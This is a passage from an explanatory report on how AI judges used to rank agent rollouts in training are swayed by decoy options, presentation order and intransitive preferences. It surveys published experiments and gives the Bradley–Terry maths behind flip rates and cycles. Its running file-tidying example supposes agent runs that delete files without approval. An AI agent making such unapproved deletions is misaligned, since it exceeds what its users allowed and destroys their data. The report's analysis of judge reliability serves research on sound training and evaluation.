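The shifts also grew with the length of the list. When the list was padded with unrelated labels, the typical size of the shift was 0.26 for four options, 0.39 for eight and 1.02 for 255. Padding with labels from the same set produced shifts of 0.26, 0.35 and 0.80. A shift of 0.39 multiplies or divides the odds by about 1.5, enough to change the winner when two rollouts in a group of eight are close. With eight options, the shifts averaged almost zero because the odds moved one way for some texts and the other way for others.

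Most verdicts stayed the same after the change. On the banking questions, adding one label other than the paraphrase changed Jev's top choice for 5 to 6% of all texts and 14 to 16% of contested texts. Asking a separate yes/no question about each label removed these shifts but made Jev less accurate.

Results from other models match these only partly. *Rigel-Ladon* repeated the test on two more decision models. Independence of irrelevant alternatives failed for both, and a similar option again tended to draw probability from a wrong answer. Rajput and colleagues also ran their clone test on a small general language model that had every label in its prompt. On average, adding the paraphrase lowered the correct label's probability but left its odds against the rival unchanged, much as Luce's rule predicts. Jev's result on paraphrases may not carry over to AI judges, because they too have their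 options in a prompt.

*Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes a similar instability in answers to survey questions. In its example, a model asked how important family is gives "very important" a probability of 84% and "not very important" 7%. Removing the option "not at all important", which had received very little probability, changes these figures to 75% and 15%. The extreme option had therefore lowered the probability of the milder answer beside it, "not very important". This fits a similarity effect and is the opposite of a compromise effect, which would have raised the milder answer's probability.

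### Near-copies among chatbot answers

Bakshi and colleagues tested AI judges on a more typical task. Eight models answered 200 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous answers. Four judges (DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 5.5) then chose the best of two or three answers and replied with a single letter. The judges made 138,400 choices in total.

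Some menus contained answers from two sibling models, such as Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B, and from an unrelated outsider. To test whether the second sibling took votes mainly from the first, the researchers replaced its answer with a placebo, an answer from another unrelated model of about the same strength. They then calculated δ, the log-odds of choosing the outsider over the first sibling when the second sibling was present, minus the same log-odds with the placebo. Luce's rule makes δ zero, a similarity effect makes it positive and an attraction effect would make it negative. The placebo had to match the second sibling in strength because a judge that sometimes picks a position regardless of the answer in it can shift these odds whenever the placebo and the second sibling's answer differ in quality.

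The average δ was +0.10, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.16, so a sibling raised the outsider's odds by about 10%. The estimate was positive for every judge, but it pools choices across all prompts, which can create a similarity effect that is absent from every individual choice.

This happens when siblings are strong on the same prompts. Suppose that each sibling has a strength of 3 and the outsider has 1 on half the prompts, and that these strengths are reversed on the other half. When the third option is a placebo that always has a strength of 2, the outsider and the first sibling each win a third of the choices. When the second sibling replaces the placebo, the outsider wins 37% and the first sibling 31%, even if the judge follows Luce's rule on every prompt.

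When Bakshi and colleagues compared choices within each prompt, the average shift fell to +0.03, with an interval from −0.03 to +0.09. Only two of the four judges, GPT-4.1 nano and DeepSeek V3.2, still showed a clear similarity effect, each with a shift of +0.12. The estimates for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 5.5 were −0.04 and −0.10, and both intervals included zero. The within-prompt result matters more for training because all the rollouts in a group attempt the same task.

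There was also one result in the other direction, with Claude Haiku 5.5 as the judge. When the siblings were a large and a small version of the same model, the large one took votes from the outsider instead of from its sibling. This may be an attraction effect, since a small model's answer beside a similar but better one is probably the closest thing to a dominated decoy in this experiment. However, it was the only such result among eight combinations of judge and sibling type.

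People's votes show a related pattern even with two answers. Using the 1.8 million Arena votes, Bakshi and colleagues added a multiplier k to the Bradley–Terry model:

log-odds that i beats j = k (s_i − s_j)

With k set to 1 for unrelated models, the estimates were 1.37 for versions of the same model, 1.26 for different sizes from one generation and 1.12 for other models from the same laboratory. A k of 1.37 raises a predicted win rate of 70% to 76%. A smaller set of votes from 2025 gave less certain estimates of 1.24, 1.15 and 1.17, respectively.

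The likely reason is that related models share most of their strengths and habits, so the vote depends on the few details that differ. Some of these details seem superficial, since similar wording and formatting predicted the effect better than similar meaning. If two rollouts from one agent differ only in an unapproved deletion, a judge that detects it could be more decisive than the scores imply.

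Bakshi and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis for reward models. In an older set of human votes on summaries, k was 1.17 for pairs written by the same model, but the result did not hold in the training portion alone.

In theory, the two findings are connected, because a nested logit, a choice model that groups similar options, uses one parameter to predict both the decisive votes between near-copies and the votes an option loses to a near-copy on a larger menu. But when the researchers estimated that parameter from the AI judges' pairwise choices, it predicted the three-answer choices worse than Luce's rule did for three of the four judges. Pairwise choices are therefore a poor guide to how a judge will choose from a larger group. Human evidence on larger menus is also limited. When 1,396 people rated two to four answers on one screen, the similarity effect was clear only for Claude 2.0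 and 2.1.

### Why the direction matters

In the file-tidying example, where decoy D resembles A, an attraction effect would help A, the less safe run. A similarity effect would take support from A and extend B's lead. The AI judges' pooled shift of 0.10 would raise B's share of the choices between A and B from 60% to 62%. Jev's paraphrase shift of 0.36 would raise it to 68%.

Neither the similarity effect nor the attraction effect favours safety in general, because a decoy that resembled B would reverse both results. If seven of eight rollouts delete files, the similarity effect would split support for deletion among the seven and help the one rollout that doesn't delete files. The attraction effect would instead help whichever of the seven was most clearly better than another of the seven. A developer who was wrong about the direction of the bias would increase it by trying to correct it.

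### What might explain the disagreement

The studies' results probably differ mostly because of how the added option compared with the existing ones. Valkanova and Yordanov, like Itzhak and colleagues, added options that were clearly worse than the target. Rajput and colleagues added labels that resembled another label, but labels have no attributes on which one can dominate another, and they leave tests of dominance and compromise to future work. Bakshi and colleagues added answers from sibling models that were often real contenders. A close substitute should divide support, while a clearly worse version gives the judge a reason to prefer the better one. If so, the studies do not contradict each other. A group of rollouts can contain both kinds of option, and the judge's error would depend on whether a similar run was about as good or clearly worse.

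The attraction effect may also depend on whether the options are described with numbers, since the model has to notice that one option dominates another. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that every model it tested always chose the dominant option when the options had numerical returns and risks. Dominance is much harder to spot between two long logs. In people, too, the attraction effect often disappears without numbers. But none of these experiments gave the same model the same options both as numbers and as prose, so we can't separate the effect of format from the effects of other differences between the studies.

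Memory of famous experiments is a weaker explanation on its own. The untuned models that Itzhak and colleagues tested showed almost no attraction effect, though they were presumably trained on much of the same literature as their tuned versions. Tuning could still have led the models to apply what they had learned from that literature, and the headline experiment by Peng and colleagues makes that plausible.

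There is little reason to think that newer models no longer show these effects. GPT-4 showed a larger attraction effect than GPT-3.5 when they acted as recruiters. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on choices between a standard and a premium product. Instead of a third option, it added a line of context, such as whether the buyer wanted a treat or was making an ordinary purchase. On average, the models chose the premium product more than twice as often with cues that suggested pleasure as with cues that suggested practicality. The cues mattered most when the choice was close, and larger models were not reliably less sensitive to them.

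None of the three-option experiments included the strongest models of late 2026, and the newest judge they tested was Claude Haiku 5.5. Most also required the judge to answer immediately with a letter, a rating or a set of probabilities. Judges of agent trajectories often write an analysis first, but that may not prevent these effects. Sun and colleagues let four Qwen 3 models reason before choosing and found that reasoning did not reliably reduce the influence of context and could increase it.

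## How far does presentation order sway AI judges?

Tests published in 2026 found that swapping the order of two options changes an AI judge's verdict in anywhere from 11% to 80% of pairs. All of these tests used text, such as summaries, stories and chatbot answers. Judges usually favour one position, but which one can change with the task, the quality of the options and the layout of the prompt. Order matters most when the two options are close in quality. It can also override a weak preference that appears only over many repeated calls to the judge.

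### Flip rates, slot bias and noise

Besides the flip rate, a swap test can measure signed bias, which shows the direction of the effect. One such measure is the share of all judgments in which the judge picks the option shown first. If the judge may answer "equal", the test can also measure tie disagreement, the share of pairs in which the judge answers "equal" in one order and picks a winner in the other.

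The simplest model of an order effect adds one number to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(first option wins) = sigmoid(d + b)

Here d is the first option's score minus the second's, and b is the slot bias, which is positive if the judge favours the first slot. The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^−x), turns log-odds into a probability. Swapping the options reverses the sign of d but does not change b. If option A is better by d, its log-odds of winning are d + b from the first slot and d − b from the second. Half the sum of these two numbers is d, and half the difference is b. A researcher who tests only one order measures d + b and cannot separate the option's advantage from the slot bias. In *BayesJudge*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) prove this for a version of the model that also allows ties.

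If the two verdicts on a pair are independent, the model implies that

flip rate = cosh(b) / (cosh(b) + cosh(d))

where cosh(x) is the average of e^x and e^−x. It equals 1 at zero and grows as x moves away from zero in either direction. A large quality gap therefore makes flips rare, and they are most common when d is close to zero. The table gives some examples. Each column describes a judge by how often its favoured slot would win between two equally good options.

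| Better option's win rate without slot bias | Favoured slot wins 50% (no bias) | 60% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (equally good) | 50% | 52% | 68% | 98% |
| 70% | 42% | 44% | 61% | 97% |
| 90% | 18% | 19% | 32% | 92% |
| 99% | 2% | 2% | 4% | 50% |

The first two columns are almost the same, so flip rate is a poor way to detect mild bias. Signed bias does show the difference, because the first slot wins 50% of judgments in one case and 60% in the other.

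High flip rates are easier to interpret because, under this model, random noise alone cannot push the rate above 50%. A rate above 50% requires b to be larger than d. A researcher can also measure the noise directly by sending the same prompt twice. If the judge has no slot bias, the flip rate should equal the share of verdicts that change between identical calls, and any excess comes from the order.

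### Results by judge and task

Lianmin Zheng and colleagues reported position bias in AI judges in 2023, and Peiyi Wang and colleagues soon showed that it could change which of two models ranked higher. The judges they tested are now several generations old, but newer ones still show the bias.

In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had four open models from 2024 compare chatbot answers to 194 prompts. Each model judged 1,164 pairs in both orders, and the verdict flipped in 55.4% of the 4,656 cases. The rate was 78.8% for Gemma 2, 53.4% for Yi 1.5, 47.3% for Llama 3.1 and 42.1% for Qwen 2.5. The answer shown first won 77.8% of all judgments.

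Gemma and Yi have flip rates above 50%, the most that noise alone would produce, while the flip rates of Llama and Qwen could reflect either noise or a mild bias. If all the answers had been equally good, Gemma would have had to pick the first one 88% of the time to flip so often. Any real differences in quality would mean that its bias was even stronger.

Three other tests cover newer models and several kinds of text:

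- Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, compared summaries of 200 science articles from the Guardian. They kept the summaries close to the same length, because longer ones had otherwise won 74% of decided comparisons.
- Zhang and colleagues used SummEval, an older collection of summaries with human ratings. Their judges replied with a single letter and could declare a tie.
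- Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, used creative writing with a mean length of about 3,500 tokens (words or parts of words) and medical reviews of about 4,800.

The next table gives the flip rates. The ranges for news summaries cover two prompt layouts. The pair counts for the long texts assume that each judgment in the benchmark covers one pair in one order.

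| Judge | Released | News summaries (Zarei and colleagues) | SummEval, ties allowed (Zhang and colleagues) | Creative writing (Chen and colleagues) | Medical reviews (Chen and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pairs per judge* | | *1,200 per layout* | *1,000* | *263* | *90* |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2024 | 28–46% | 30% | 79% | 49% |
| GPT-5-mini | 2025 | 27–49% | | | |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 2025 | 24–25% | | | |
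| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2025 | 33–53% | | | |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2025 | | 80% | | |
| Qwen3-32B, without thinking | 2025 | | | 16% | 21% |
| Qwen3-32B, with thinking | 2025 | | | 21% | 38% |
| Qwen3-Max | 2025 | | | 43% | 39% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2025 | | | 46% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2026 | | 11% | 62% | 46% |
| GLM-5.1 | 2026 | | | 18% | 33% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 2026 | | | 11% | 23% |

A judge's apparent reliability can vary widely between tasks. DeepSeek-V4-Flash flipped on 11% of the SummEval pairs and 62% of the creative writing pairs. The option to declare a tie probably explains part of this gap, since a tie in either order cannot count as a flip. Still, a low flip rate on short summaries is only weak evidence of how a judge will handle longer material.

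Claude Haiku 4.5 had an extreme bias toward the second position. In both orders, it chose whichever summary came second for 794 pairs and whichever came first for one pair. In the notation used here, Zhang and colleagues estimate b at about −4.7 for Haiku, −1.1 for GPT-4o-mini and −0.2 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. If two summaries are equally good and the judge picks a winner, the second would win about 99%, 76% and 55% of the time, respectively. To have an even chance with Haiku, a summary shown first would need to be good enough to win 99% of unbiased comparisons.

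Newer models are not reliably more consistent. Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5.1 did fairly well on creative writing, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash, from the same year, did worse than most of the older judges. GPT-5.2 had the highest flip rate on the medical reviews, although the margin of error with 90 pairs is about 10 points. On both tasks, Qwen3-32B had a higher flip rate when it used thinking before the verdict. None of the judges in the table is among the strongest models of late 2026, so these numbers are at best a rough guide to those models.

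A judge that gives the same verdict in both orders can still be wrong. On creative writing, Kimi-K2.6 agreed with human preferences 56% of the time and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 58%, averaged over both orders. A flipped pair is right in one order and wrong in the other, so it contributes 50% regardless of the judge's skill. Assuming no ties, DeepSeek-V4-Flash must have agreed with humans on about 72% of the pairs where its verdict held, compared with 57% for Kimi-K2.6, even though DeepSeek-V4-Flash had a much stronger slot bias.

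### Prompt layout and the option to answer "equal"

Zarei and colleagues placed the original article either before or after the two summaries. The article's position often changed which slot the judge favoured, though it should make no difference to which summary is better. The table shows how often each slot won in both orders when the judge had to pick a winner.

| Judge | Article before: first slot | Article before: second slot | Article after: first slot | Article after: second slot |
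|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 52% | 1% | 7% | 26% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 11% | 17% | 10% | 36% |
| GPT-5-mini | 15% | 12% | 8% | 40% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 19% | 6% | 11% | 12% |

In seven of the eight combinations of row and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. The exception was GPT-4o-mini, which leaned towards the second slot in both layouts. A developer therefore cannot measure a judge's slot bias once and assume the result will hold when the prompt template changes.

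The researchers also sent each prompt three times for 50 of the articles, with the article placed after the summaries. GPT-4o-mini changed its verdict between identical calls only 1.6% of the time, so order accounts for nearly all of its 46% flip rate in this layout. GPT-OSS-120b changed 15% of its verdicts between identical calls and had a flip rate of 24%. More than half of its flips may therefore be noise, which fits the even split between its two slots.

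Letting the judges answer "equal" made flips rarer in seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout. But total disagreement between the two orders rose in six of the eight, because the judges often answered "equal" in one order and picked a winner in the other. For GPT-5-mini with the article first, flips fell from 27% to 13%, but these tie disagreements added another 26%.

The extra "equal" option also affected judges that hardly used it. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered "equal" for one of 1,200 pairs when the article came first, yet its flip rate rose from 53% to 70%. With the article last, the first slot's share of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts rose from 37% to 60%, so its bias shifted from the second slot to the first. The additive model cannot account for this, because b should be a property of the judge, not of the verdicts it can choose from.

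### When order overrides a preference

An order effect does little harm when the options are equally good, but it is more serious if the judge prefers one option and picks the other because of its position. Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025) distinguish these cases in *Fragile Preferences* by changing the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. At temperature 0, the model almost always gives its most likely answer. At temperature 1, it samples answers according to their probabilities, so a weaker preference can show up over many calls.

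They present each pair equally often in both orders and sort the judge's preferences into three classes:

| Class | Result at temperature 0 | Result at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Robust preference for A | A wins almost every time | A wins more than half the time |
| Fragile preference for A | One slot wins almost every time, so A wins about half | A wins more than half the time |
| Indifference | One slot wins almost every time, so A wins about half | A wins half the time |

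Their example gives option A a value of 5 and option B a value of 5.1, with a bonus of 0.2 for coming first. At temperature 0, whichever option comes first wins (5.2 against 5.1 for A, 5.3 against 5 for B), so the judge looks indifferent even though it values B more. Adding random noise of up to 0.4 in either direction, to represent a higher temperature, reveals the preference. A then wins 62.5% of the time when it comes first, while B wins 87.5% of the time when it comes first. Across both orders, B wins 62.5% of the time.

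Yin and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B, all from 2024, on paint colours for a child's room and on résumés for four professions. For each model, they used one pair of colours at each of four quality levels, making 12 pairs in total. At temperature 0, one position won at least 98% of the time for all 12 pairs. They then made 600 calls per pair at temperature 1 and found a statistically significant preference in eight of the pairs.

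At temperature 1, for instance, Claude 3 Haiku chose the colour Pale Linen over Oyster in 64% of calls. At temperature 0, it picked whichever came second, so when Oyster was second, it picked the colour it chose less often at temperature 1. Five of 12 résumé pairs also showed a significant preference, the strongest being 66% to 34%.

These results show that order can override a preference, but not how often this happens in ordinary use. The researchers selected pairs in which neither option won consistently, and most of the preferences they found were weak. The colour experiment also has no outside standard of quality, so "worse" means only that the model chose that colour less often over many calls.

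Higher temperatures help because averaging over both orders then cancels the slot bias b in the additive model. If the quality gap d is positive, A's average win rate stays above 50% however large b is, though a large b brings it so close to 50% that detecting the difference takes many more calls. At temperature 0, a quality gap smaller than b can't be detected at all. The temperature can't be raised for every judge, since Zarei and colleagues note that the interface for GPT-5-mini has no temperature setting.

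All three models tended to favour the first option when both were good and the second when both were poor. With résumés at temperature 1, GPT-4o-mini chose the first candidate every time in the best group and the second every time in the weakest. Claude 4 Sonnet, a stronger model from 2025, showed the same pattern with colours, choosing the first 91% of the time for the best pair and 2% of the time for the worst.

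A single value of b for each judge hides this kind of reversal. GPT-4o-mini chose the first colour 98%, 89%, 31% and 21% of the time across the four quality levels, which averages to about 60%. That average suggests a mild preference for the first slot, but the model had a strong bias at every level. A developer who tests a judge on good answers might likewise get the direction of its bias wrong for poor ones.

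With three options, AI judges sometimes favored the middle one. GPT-4o-mini chose the middle résumé 82 to 92% of the time in every group except the best, where it chose the first one 90% of the time. This could easily distort a test of the compromise effect, because a researcher who lists the options from one extreme to the other also puts the compromise in the middle. Averaging over all six orders, as Valkanova and Yordanov did, avoids this problem.

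Order also affected GPT-4o-mini's choices more than gender did. When the two candidates differed in gender, the model chose the résumé in its favoured slot 92.8% of the time, about as often as when they had the same gender. At temperature 0, it chose the woman 54.8% of the time.

### People and models choosing the same products

In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models and 30 people the same choices between products. The models included GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from 2025. Each model acted as a shopping agent with two product pages open in separate browser tabs and had to add one product to the cart. The researchers used 50 pairs of similar products and varied whether one carried a label such as "best seller". The people each made 50 of these choices in a simpler two-option interface.

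People were 4 percentage points more likely to choose a product if they saw it first, a split of about 52 to 48. A sample of 1,500 choices is too small to reliably distinguish this from an even split. Order mattered less to people than ratings (5 points), price (9.4) or persuasive labels (9.9).

The models responded more strongly than people to ratings, prices, labels and order, by 90 points or more in the most extreme case. That maximum is across all four factors, so it doesn't show that order alone could decide a model's choice. The models were also shopping, not evaluating another model's work. Even so, the comparison gives little reason to think that order affects AI judges only as much as it affects people.

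### Possible causes

One proposed cause is causal attention, the rule in most language models that each token can draw only on the text before it. Zarei and colleagues cite 2025 work by Xinyi Wu and colleagues, which found that this rule biases attention towards earlier positions. That bias could help explain why Awuni's four judges favoured the first answer so often. It cannot on its own explain why Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured the second summary so strongly, or why moving the article reversed DeepSeek-V3.1's preference. Yin and colleagues also distinguish a bias towards certain positions in the input from a preference for certain places in a list of options.

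Order effects can occur without answer labels. In the colour experiment, the prompt named two colours without letters or numbers, and the model replied with the name of one. Labels can't explain the effect of layout either, since Zarei and colleagues called the first summary A and the second B wherever they put the article. Some judges could still be more likely to produce one letter than the other, such as A rather than B, which could add to the bias. To measure this, a researcher would have to change the labels while keeping the order fixed, which neither experiment did.

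The models might also have learned order effects from text written by people. Yin and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the effects, because they know of no human equivalent for the preference for middle options or for the shift in preference from the first option to the last as quality falls. They conjecture that a model compares each option with a standard it learned in training. This would favour the first option when both are above the standard and a later one when both are below it. They acknowledge that this doesn't readily explain the preference for middle options.

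The last explanation, suggested by Zarei and colleagues, is that judges rely on position when they can't easily tell two options apart. Pairs that a judge called "equal" in both orders were more alike in wording and meaning than pairs for which it picked winners. But pairs whose verdicts flipped with the order were hardly more alike than pairs whose verdicts held, with average similarity scores of 0.876 and 0.868. This doesn't refute the idea, because similar text is only a rough proxy for similar quality, but it does mean that developers can't find the vulnerable pairs just by looking for nearly identical text.

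Asking about one criterion at a time gives better evidence. Judges first wrote an analysis of each summary and could then answer "equal". They mostly called the summaries equally fluent, and their fluency verdicts typically differed between orders for 4% of pairs. Order had the most influence on informativeness, which requires comparing the facts that each summary kept. Judges usually picked a winner on that criterion, and their verdicts typically differed between orders for 43% of pairs.

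## Are AI judges' preferences transitive, and what do cycles do to training?

AI judges' preferences are mostly transitive. With each pair shown in both orders, GPT-4-Turbo produced a cycle in 0.2 to 2.9% of trios, compared with 25% for a judge choosing at random. Cycles become more common as the options get closer in quality, and rollouts in a training group are often close because the same agent produced them. Most measured cycles look like the result of noise or slot bias, and a training method can safely discard them. A few may come from real trade-offs between criteria, and discarding those cycles settles the trade-off arbitrarily.

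### Counting cycles

Three options make three pairs, and each pair has two possible winners, so there are eight possible sets of verdicts. Six match a ranking, and the other two are cycles, one in each direction. A judge that tosses a fair coin for each pair therefore produces a cycle in 25% of trios. This chance rate rises quickly with group size. With four options, 24 of the 64 possible sets match a ranking, so 62.5% of groups contain at least one cycle, and with eight options almost every group does.

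Now suppose that there is a true ranking and the judge gets each pair right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of a cycle in a trio is

p²(1 − p) + p(1 − p)² = p(1 − p)

The first term is the chance that the judge gets both neighbouring pairs right and the outer pair wrong, and the second is the chance of the reverse. A judge that is right 80% of the time produces cycles in 16% of trios, and one that is right 90% of the time produces them in 9%. A low cycle rate doesn't show that a judge is accurate, because a judge that always prefers the longer answer never produces a cycle.

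Ties make the count harder to interpret. A judge may call A and B equal, call B and C equal, and still prefer A to C. No ranking fits these verdicts, but they are reasonable if the differences between A and B and between B and C are too small for the judge to notice, but the larger one between A and C isn't. With ties allowed, 14 of the 27 possible sets of verdicts on A, B and C don't fit any ranking, so studies that count such cases as intransitive report higher rates.

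### Noise, slot bias and trade-offs

A cycle caused by noise disappears or changes direction when the same prompts are run again, but one caused by slot bias can survive any number of repeats. Suppose a judge always picks the option shown first. If the prompts show A before B, B before C, and C before A, it produces a cycle every time. If the last prompt shows A before C instead, the same judge produces a consistent ranking that copies the order of the list. Judging each pair in both orders reveals the bias, because each option then wins once.

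A cycle that persists when the comparisons are repeated and the order of the trajectories is swapped may reflect a real trade-off. In the file-tidying example, the judge could prefer B (70% finished, no deletions) to A (90%, one deletion), A to E (100%, four deletions), and E to B, for a different reason each time. Asking about one criterion at a time should remove this cycle, since ranking by deletions alone or by work finished alone cannot produce one.

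A judge that switches between consistent rankings could produce even a stable majority cycle, as Regenwetter and colleagues argued about people. Under their limit, such a judge's three win rates around a cycle can add up to at most 2. Switching could therefore explain a cycle in which each option beats the next 60% of the time, where the sum is 1.8, but not one in which each wins 80% of the time, where the sum is 2.4.

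### How often judges produce cycles

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo compare chatbot answers to the instructions in AlpacaEval, a standard test set. They showed each pair in both orders, called the judge twice per order, and averaged the probabilities it gave to each answer. Their hard metric is the percentage of instructions on which a judge's verdicts on three answers fit no ranking. The main version counts averages between 47.5% and 52.5% as ties, and another version has no tie band.

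| Models that wrote the three answers | GPT-4-Turbo, with tie band | GPT-4-Turbo, without | GPT-3.5-Turbo, with tie band | GPT-3.5-Turbo, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All far apart in quality | 4.0% | 0.2% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| One strong, two weaker and close | 6.0% | 1.2% | 22.5% | 0.2% |
| Two close, one weaker | 4.0% | 1.0% | 22.9% | 1.9% |
| All close | 8.4% | 2.9% | 20.9% | 2.0% |

Only the figures without the tie band are comparable to the 25% expected from coin tosses. GPT-4-Turbo's rate rose about tenfold as the models got closer in performance but stayed far below that level. GPT-3.5-Turbo's low rate is misleading, because on over 96% of instructions at least one of its three verdicts changed when the answers were shown in the opposite order. Xu and colleagues suspect that once the effects of the two orders cancel out, fixed biases, such as a preference for longer answers, decide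 the winner. That would make the judge's verdicts transitive without making them accurate.

The soft metric also uses the strength of each preference. Under Bradley–Terry, the log-odds for two pairs predict the log-odds for the third. The metric is the Jensen–Shannon divergence (a standard measure of how much two distributions differ) between the predicted and observed probabilities, averaged over the three pairs. For GPT-4-Turbo, it rose from 0.112 when the models were far apart to 0.143 when they were close, while for GPT-3.5-Turbo it stayed near 0.26 throughout.

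The same failure appears in overall win rates. As a judge, GPT-4-Turbo gave its own answers a 50% win rate against GPT-4o's, and gave GPT-4o's a 68% win rate against Claude 3 Opus's. That implies a 68% win rate for GPT-4-Turbo against Claude 3 Opus, but the judge gave it 72%. Xu and colleagues found no cycles in these averages among 20 models, but one appeared when they called the judge only once per pair, in a random order.

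Nearly all the cycles on individual instructions occurred where swapping the order of the answers changed a verdict. When all three answers came from closely matched models, GPT-4-Turbo produced 23 cycles without the tie band, only one of which was among the 217 instructions where every verdict stayed the same after the swap. This is consistent with slot bias causing the cycles but doesn't prove it, because closely matched answers make both changed verdicts and other kinds of cycle more likely. The result leaves very little evidence of real trade-offs in this experiment.

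Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, show that the rate of intransitivity also depends on how a developer turns the judge's output into a verdict. They used answers from MT-Bench, a set of two-turn chat questions, and showed the judge each pair in both orders. In one method, they took the judge's most likely choice in each order and called the pair a tie if the two choices disagreed. In another, they averaged the judge's probabilities over both orders before picking a winner. The table gives the share of trios that violated transitivity.

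| Method | Coin-toss level | GPT-4o, with reasoning | GPT-4o, without | Llama 3.1 8B, with reasoning | Llama 3.1 8B, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, most likely answer | 59% | 2.6% | 2.2% | 23.4% | 21.8% |
| Pairwise, averaged probabilities | 25% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 4.0% | 2.3% |
| Pointwise, chance of a higher score | n/a | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

The coin-toss level is higher in the first row because a random judge's verdicts in the two orders disagree half the time. Those disagreements count as ties, which can also violate transitivity. Keeping the probabilities cut Llama's violation rate by a factor of six to nine, so most of its apparent contradictions came from discarding how strong its preferences were.

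The last row shows that even pointwise scores can form cycles if they vary. Suppose one answer is equally likely to score 2, 4 or 9, a second 1, 6 or 8, and a third 3, 5 or 7. The first outscores the second in five of the nine possible combinations, and so does the second against the third and the third against the first. All three average 5, so comparing averages gives a three-way tie.

Written reasoning increased intransitivity in every pairwise comparison, although it made Llama's pairwise verdicts more accurate. Xu and colleagues also found that asking GPT-4-Turbo to reason first reduced order flips but raised the number of cycles from 23 to 47. Wang and colleagues observed that a judge puts almost all its probability on one answer after writing an analysis, which may explain the increase. If the judge then picks different answers in the two orders, the averaged probability is near 50%,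 and the winner depends on a trivial difference.

### Judges of similar answers

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran the closest of these tests to agent training, in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* They gave 13 judges 650 questions with six answers each and had them compare all 15 pairs of answers in both orders. In the easy set, six models of very different ability wrote the answers. In the hard set, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six, much as one agent generates all the rollouts in a group.

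The contradiction score is the smallest number of the 30 verdicts that would have to change for them all to match one ranking, ties included. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most consistent judge, scored 1.09 on the easy set and 4.08 on the hard one. Most of both scores comes from order effects rather than cycles. A pair whose verdict depends on the order always needs at least one change. On the hard set, 25% of Gemini's pairs were like this, which accounts for 3.75 of the 4.08. The remaining 0.33 is the least that contradictions between pairs could have contributed. The same subtraction leaves between 0.16 and 0.86 for the 13 judges on the hard set, and about 0.01 for Gemini on the easy one.

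The score was still 1.54 for 20 graduate students judging a sample of 50 hard questions. Feng and colleagues gave the two orders of each pair to different students, so disagreements between students also raised the score, and it doesn't show that individual people are less consistent than the models.

Feng and colleagues suspected that judges change their criteria from pair to pair. They had a judge write one rubric for each question and apply it to every pair, which reduced order flips by 16.1% and the contradiction score by 11.0%. Since flips make up nearly all of that score, it should have fallen by about 16% too. If both percentages describe the same runs, contradictions between pairs became slightly more visible, not rarer. This makes sense because a flipped pair is scored in whichever direction fits best, while a pair that stops flipping can be scored in only one direction.

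Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Blackwell*, tested the trade-off explanation more directly. Their judge, Qwen3-14B, compared answers to 100 prompts using a checklist written for each prompt. It judged each pair five times, and they averaged the results over both orders. Asking about each checklist item separately produced fewer cycles than asking for one overall verdict, so combining criteria probably caused some of the cycles. But cycles remained on single items and became more common as the number of answers grew. They also counted how often no answer beat all the others. This count is a better guide than the number of cycles to whether the choice of the best rollout is affected, because a cycle among the weakest answers doesn't prevent a clear winner.

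### What a cycle does to scores

Suppose that, with the orders balanced, the judge in the file-tidying example picks B over A 80% of the time, A over E 70%, and E over B 60%. Under Bradley–Terry, each log-odds is a difference between two scores, so the log-odds around the loop must cancel:

(s_B − s_A) + (s_A − s_E) + (s_E − s_B) = 0

The judge's log-odds are 1.39, 0.85 and 0.41, which add up to 2.64. No choice of scores can reproduce them.

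A Bradley–Terry fit still gives each trajectory a score, set so that the model predicts the right total number of wins for each. B's expected total is 1.2 (0.8 against A and 0.4 against E), while A and E each have 0.9. The fit therefore scores A and E equally and predicts that B beats each of them 60% of the time. This reverses the judge's preference for E over B and turns its clear preference for A over E into a tie.

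The result also depends on which pairs the developer compares. If the judge never compares A with B, the other two results fit a ranking of A, then E, then B. The model would then predict that A beats B 78% of the time, even though the judge would pick B in 80% of comparisons. If the preferences were transitive and followed Bradley–Terry, skipping a pair would make the estimates somewhat less precise but would not change the ranking.

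When training uses the verdicts directly and the judge gives one verdict per pair, each trajectory in this cycle has one win and one loss. All three get the same reward, so the agent learns nothing from the group. In a larger group, a cycle can also change which trajectory ranks highest.

### Removing the contradictory verdicts

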